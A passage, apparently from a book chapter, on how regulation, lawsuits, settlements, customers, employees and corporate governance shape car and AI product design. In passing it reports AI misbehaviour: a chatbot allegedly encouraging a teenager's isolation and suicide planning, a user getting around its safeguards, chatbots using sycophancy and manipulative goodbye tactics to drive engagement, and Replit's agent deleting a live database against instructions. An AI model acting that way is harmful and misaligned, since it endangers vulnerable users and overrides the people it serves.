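In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, Nader accused car makers of neglecting dangers they knew about. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. In September 1966 President Johnson signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for every new car. Several states had already required front seat belts, and makers had begun fitting them as standard. From 1968 the federal rules required belts in all new cars, along with steering columns that gave way in a crash.

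Voters now knew more about the danger, and carmakers could no longer save money by leaving out seat belts. Drivers' needs had not changed, and the seat belt was an old invention. Carmakers competed as hard as before, but people outside the market had changed what they competed over, so competition alone cannot have determined the design.

In its announcement *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the federal road safety agency NHTSA credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), one of the studies behind the announcement, attributes only 64% of the lives saved, or 552,174, to the standards and the rest, about 310,000, to equipment that makers adopted voluntarily. The voluntary share is good evidence for premise 3, although some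 makers may have acted early because they expected a rule.

All such estimates depend on how many people would have died without the safety measures, which nobody can observe. ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety, reports one researcher's estimate that all traffic safety measures, including drunk-driving enforcement, prevented 5.8 million deaths by 2015. Seat belts save only people who wear them, and most Americans didn't wear them until states began requiring it in the 1980s.

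### Making companies pay for harm

In the earlier example, $2 of extra checks per user prevented $60 of harm to users and outsiders, but an AI company had no reason to add them if hardly any users could tell. Now suppose that injured people can sue, and that on average they recover a share *p* of their losses from the company. The checks then save it 60*p* dollars per user, so it adds them if

60*p* > 2, or *p* > 1/30.

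Liability can therefore work even if victims recover only about 3% of their losses and users never notice the checks. It makes premise 3 more accurate where quality is hidden, and it solves part of the problem with premise 5 because outsiders can sue too. But victims have to prove what caused the harm, which is easier for a mistaken bank transfer than for years of growing dependence.

The best-known suit over a chatbot is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

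A week after the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls, which it launched at the end of September. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to give likely teenagers a more restricted version automatically. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, went further after several families sued. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Both companies changed their products before any verdict. Regulators and newspapers were also pressing them, so the suits may not be the only cause.

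OpenAI now faces many more cases. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe thirteen complaints from two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent. Their main charge, though, is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. A company can partly answer such a charge by promising less, without changing the product.

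Social media companies have faced this kind of litigation for longer. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June, and KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that the companies appealed in July. Meta alone takes in that much about every 15 minutes, so the real threat came from thousands of similar cases and from a trial brought by the states, who argued that penalties could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

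Meta settled with the states on 26 August, less than ten days into that trial, and admitted no wrongdoing. Under the terms described in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta will pay $12 billion, limit teenagers' daily and night-time use of Facebook and Instagram, hide their like counts by default, and give an independent auditor access to its data. It will pay about $5 billion more and tighten the limits if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations.

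An example shows why Meta might want its rivals included. Suppose a night-time block costs a platform 5% of its revenue from teenagers if every platform has one, but 20% if teenagers can open another app instead. A company willing to give up 10% for teenagers' sake would accept the block only if its rivals had one too. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes much the same argument, that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". This claim serves Meta's interests, but it is probably true.

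The settlement changes some of the design of Meta's apps but leaves the most important feature, the feed ranked by algorithm, in place. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* points out that this feed stays on by default, and that Meta has to remind teenagers only four times a year that they can choose a chronological one. Few are likely to switch, since internal Meta data showed that fewer than 2% of young users adopted some optional safety tools and fewer than 1% of its young American users were enrolled in parental supervision. Low adoption probably also limits what OpenAI's parental controls can do, which makes the automatic restrictions for teenagers more important.

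### Laws on companion chatbots and manipulation

California's companion chatbot act, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. When they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

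The crisis procedure governs how a chatbot behaves, while the reminders only add a notice. An early draft of the bill also banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people playing slot machines, but legislators removed the ban. The act therefore doesn't stop a company from training a companion to maximise engagement.

The European Union's AI Act is more ambitious. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban also covers systems that have this effect without the company intending it, so a company can't escape it by showing that its model learned the behaviour in training.

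But the ban applies only if the technique substantially impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues studied in companion apps are manipulative, but a regulator would struggle to call an extra minute and a half of chat significant harm. The act also counts harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could bring a case over months of such goodbyes if it could obtain the company's records.

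Both laws are meant to fix premise 4 by protecting people's needs when their choices don't reflect those needs well. The laws are most useful when they change what a company may build. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, a warning label did little to counter a persuasive chatbot.

### When rules protect the wrong thing

Rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals. If checking users' ages costs any platform $20 million a year, a platform with a billion users pays two cents per user and one with a million pays $20. That cost might keep a start-up from launching, even if its product would have been better for teenagers.

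Some critics think Meta's settlement will give it this kind of advantage. AEI, a free-market think tank, complains that Google and TikTok must now pay about $5.3 billion and change their designs or risk being sued, while Meta presents itself as setting the standard. A technology law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) considers the deal cheap for Meta and a way to constrain its competitors. According to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026), the guaranteed payments are spread over ten years, so each year they amount to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

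The settlement also shows how hard it is to bind a whole industry by suing one company at a time. The stricter limits could lapse if a new app attracts five million American teenagers who spend half an hour a day on it for four months. As with OpenAI's safety framework, a less careful rival could weaken the protection. A law would not have this weakness, but *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports doubts that some of the terms would survive a constitutional challenge if a legislature imposed them.

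Rules can also preserve a poor design, as they sometimes have in car safety. From 1940, American cars had to use sealed headlamps in standard sizes. This was sensible at first, but European makers later moved to brighter lamps with replaceable bulbs, which the US government did not allow until 1983.

Airbags were a deadlier case. A federal test required them to protect an average-sized man who was not wearing a belt, so makers built airbags that inflated with great force. These airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. The regulators had imagined the wrong user, as the designers of Amsterdam's Digital City had. Regulators relaxed the test in 1997, and deaths caused by airbags fell sharply.

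These failures are a reason to write rules about results and revise them often, especially for AI, where companies replace models every few months. They are a weak argument against having rules at all, because airbags saved far more people than they killed. Simons and colleagues estimate the benefits of car safety equipment since 1968 at $17.3 trillion and the costs at about $1 trillion.

### Customers who can test what they buy

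Businesses often have more reason than individuals to care whether an AI system is right, because they pay for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which was in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can use dated versions that stay the same until the company retires them. They need this because an unannounced change could break their software. ChatGPT's ordinary users had no such choice in April 2025, when they received the update that made the model flatter them over a weekend.

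A single business customer can sometimes get a design changed. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it not to change anything. He posted about it online, and within days Replit began separating the databases that its agent works on from the ones that customers' businesses depend on. Premise 3 held here because the customer was also the user, the damage was obvious, and he could easily have switched to a competitor.

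There is less evidence that businesses in general choose models for reliability. A 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that businesses cared more about performance than price, but "performance" includes ability and speed as well as reliability. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, which suggests that the rest were either satisfied or found it hard to switch.

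Reliability for the buyer also doesn't protect everyone else. An employer wants a hiring tool that ranks applicants consistently, but a tool can do that and still be unfair. A travel site that earns commission may want an assistant that reliably recommends the expensive flight.

### Employees who object

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company decided not to renew the contract when it ran out the next year. It then published principles promising not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

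The employees changed what Google built for a while, but they did not stop the military from getting the technology, because Palantir and other contractors took over the work. Google removed its written promise in February 2025 and signed its AI contract with the Pentagon a few months later.

Premise 1 relies on builders' concern for other people, and Maven shows that this concern can affect decisions when enough builders act together. The Google employees had influence because they would have been hard to replace. Employees have less influence when a company can find staff who don't object, or when they are afraid to speak.

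A dispute at OpenAI is about employees' freedom to speak. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said its investigation found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

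The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Companies need to keep some information secret, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI was right about the rule, colleagues who are unsure what it allows may say less to outside evaluators. No public evidence shows that the dispute has changed a model.

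### Who controls the company

Some AI companies have tried to protect their decisions from investors through their legal structure. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, on 26 October 2026, sets out an unusual version, which Fortune described. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own its stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company owned by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing this control. They lose it if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

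OpenAI's non-profit foundation owned about 26% of the business after a reorganisation in October 2025. The foundation appoints the business's board, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. At the time, almost the same people sat on both boards, which made it harder for one to check the other. The state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 cite the company's non-profit status, which Bernard and Hendrix call "largely abandoned", as part of a façade of safety.

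A legal power also has little effect if people won't accept its use. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many with valuable shares at stake, threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

These structures are meant to make premise 2 truer by letting a company's leaders refuse a profitable product without losing their jobs. They may have made it easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon's terms and delay its next model, but nobody can show that a company with an ordinary board would have acted differently. So far the structures have changed who may decide, but there is no public evidence that they have changed a particular design.

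Founders who control their companies don't necessarily put users first either. Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of Meta's votes since before it went public, so shareholders could not have removed him for making Facebook less engaging. He was still reluctant to sacrifice Facebook's interaction score, and Meta accepted time limits for teenagers only after the states sued it.
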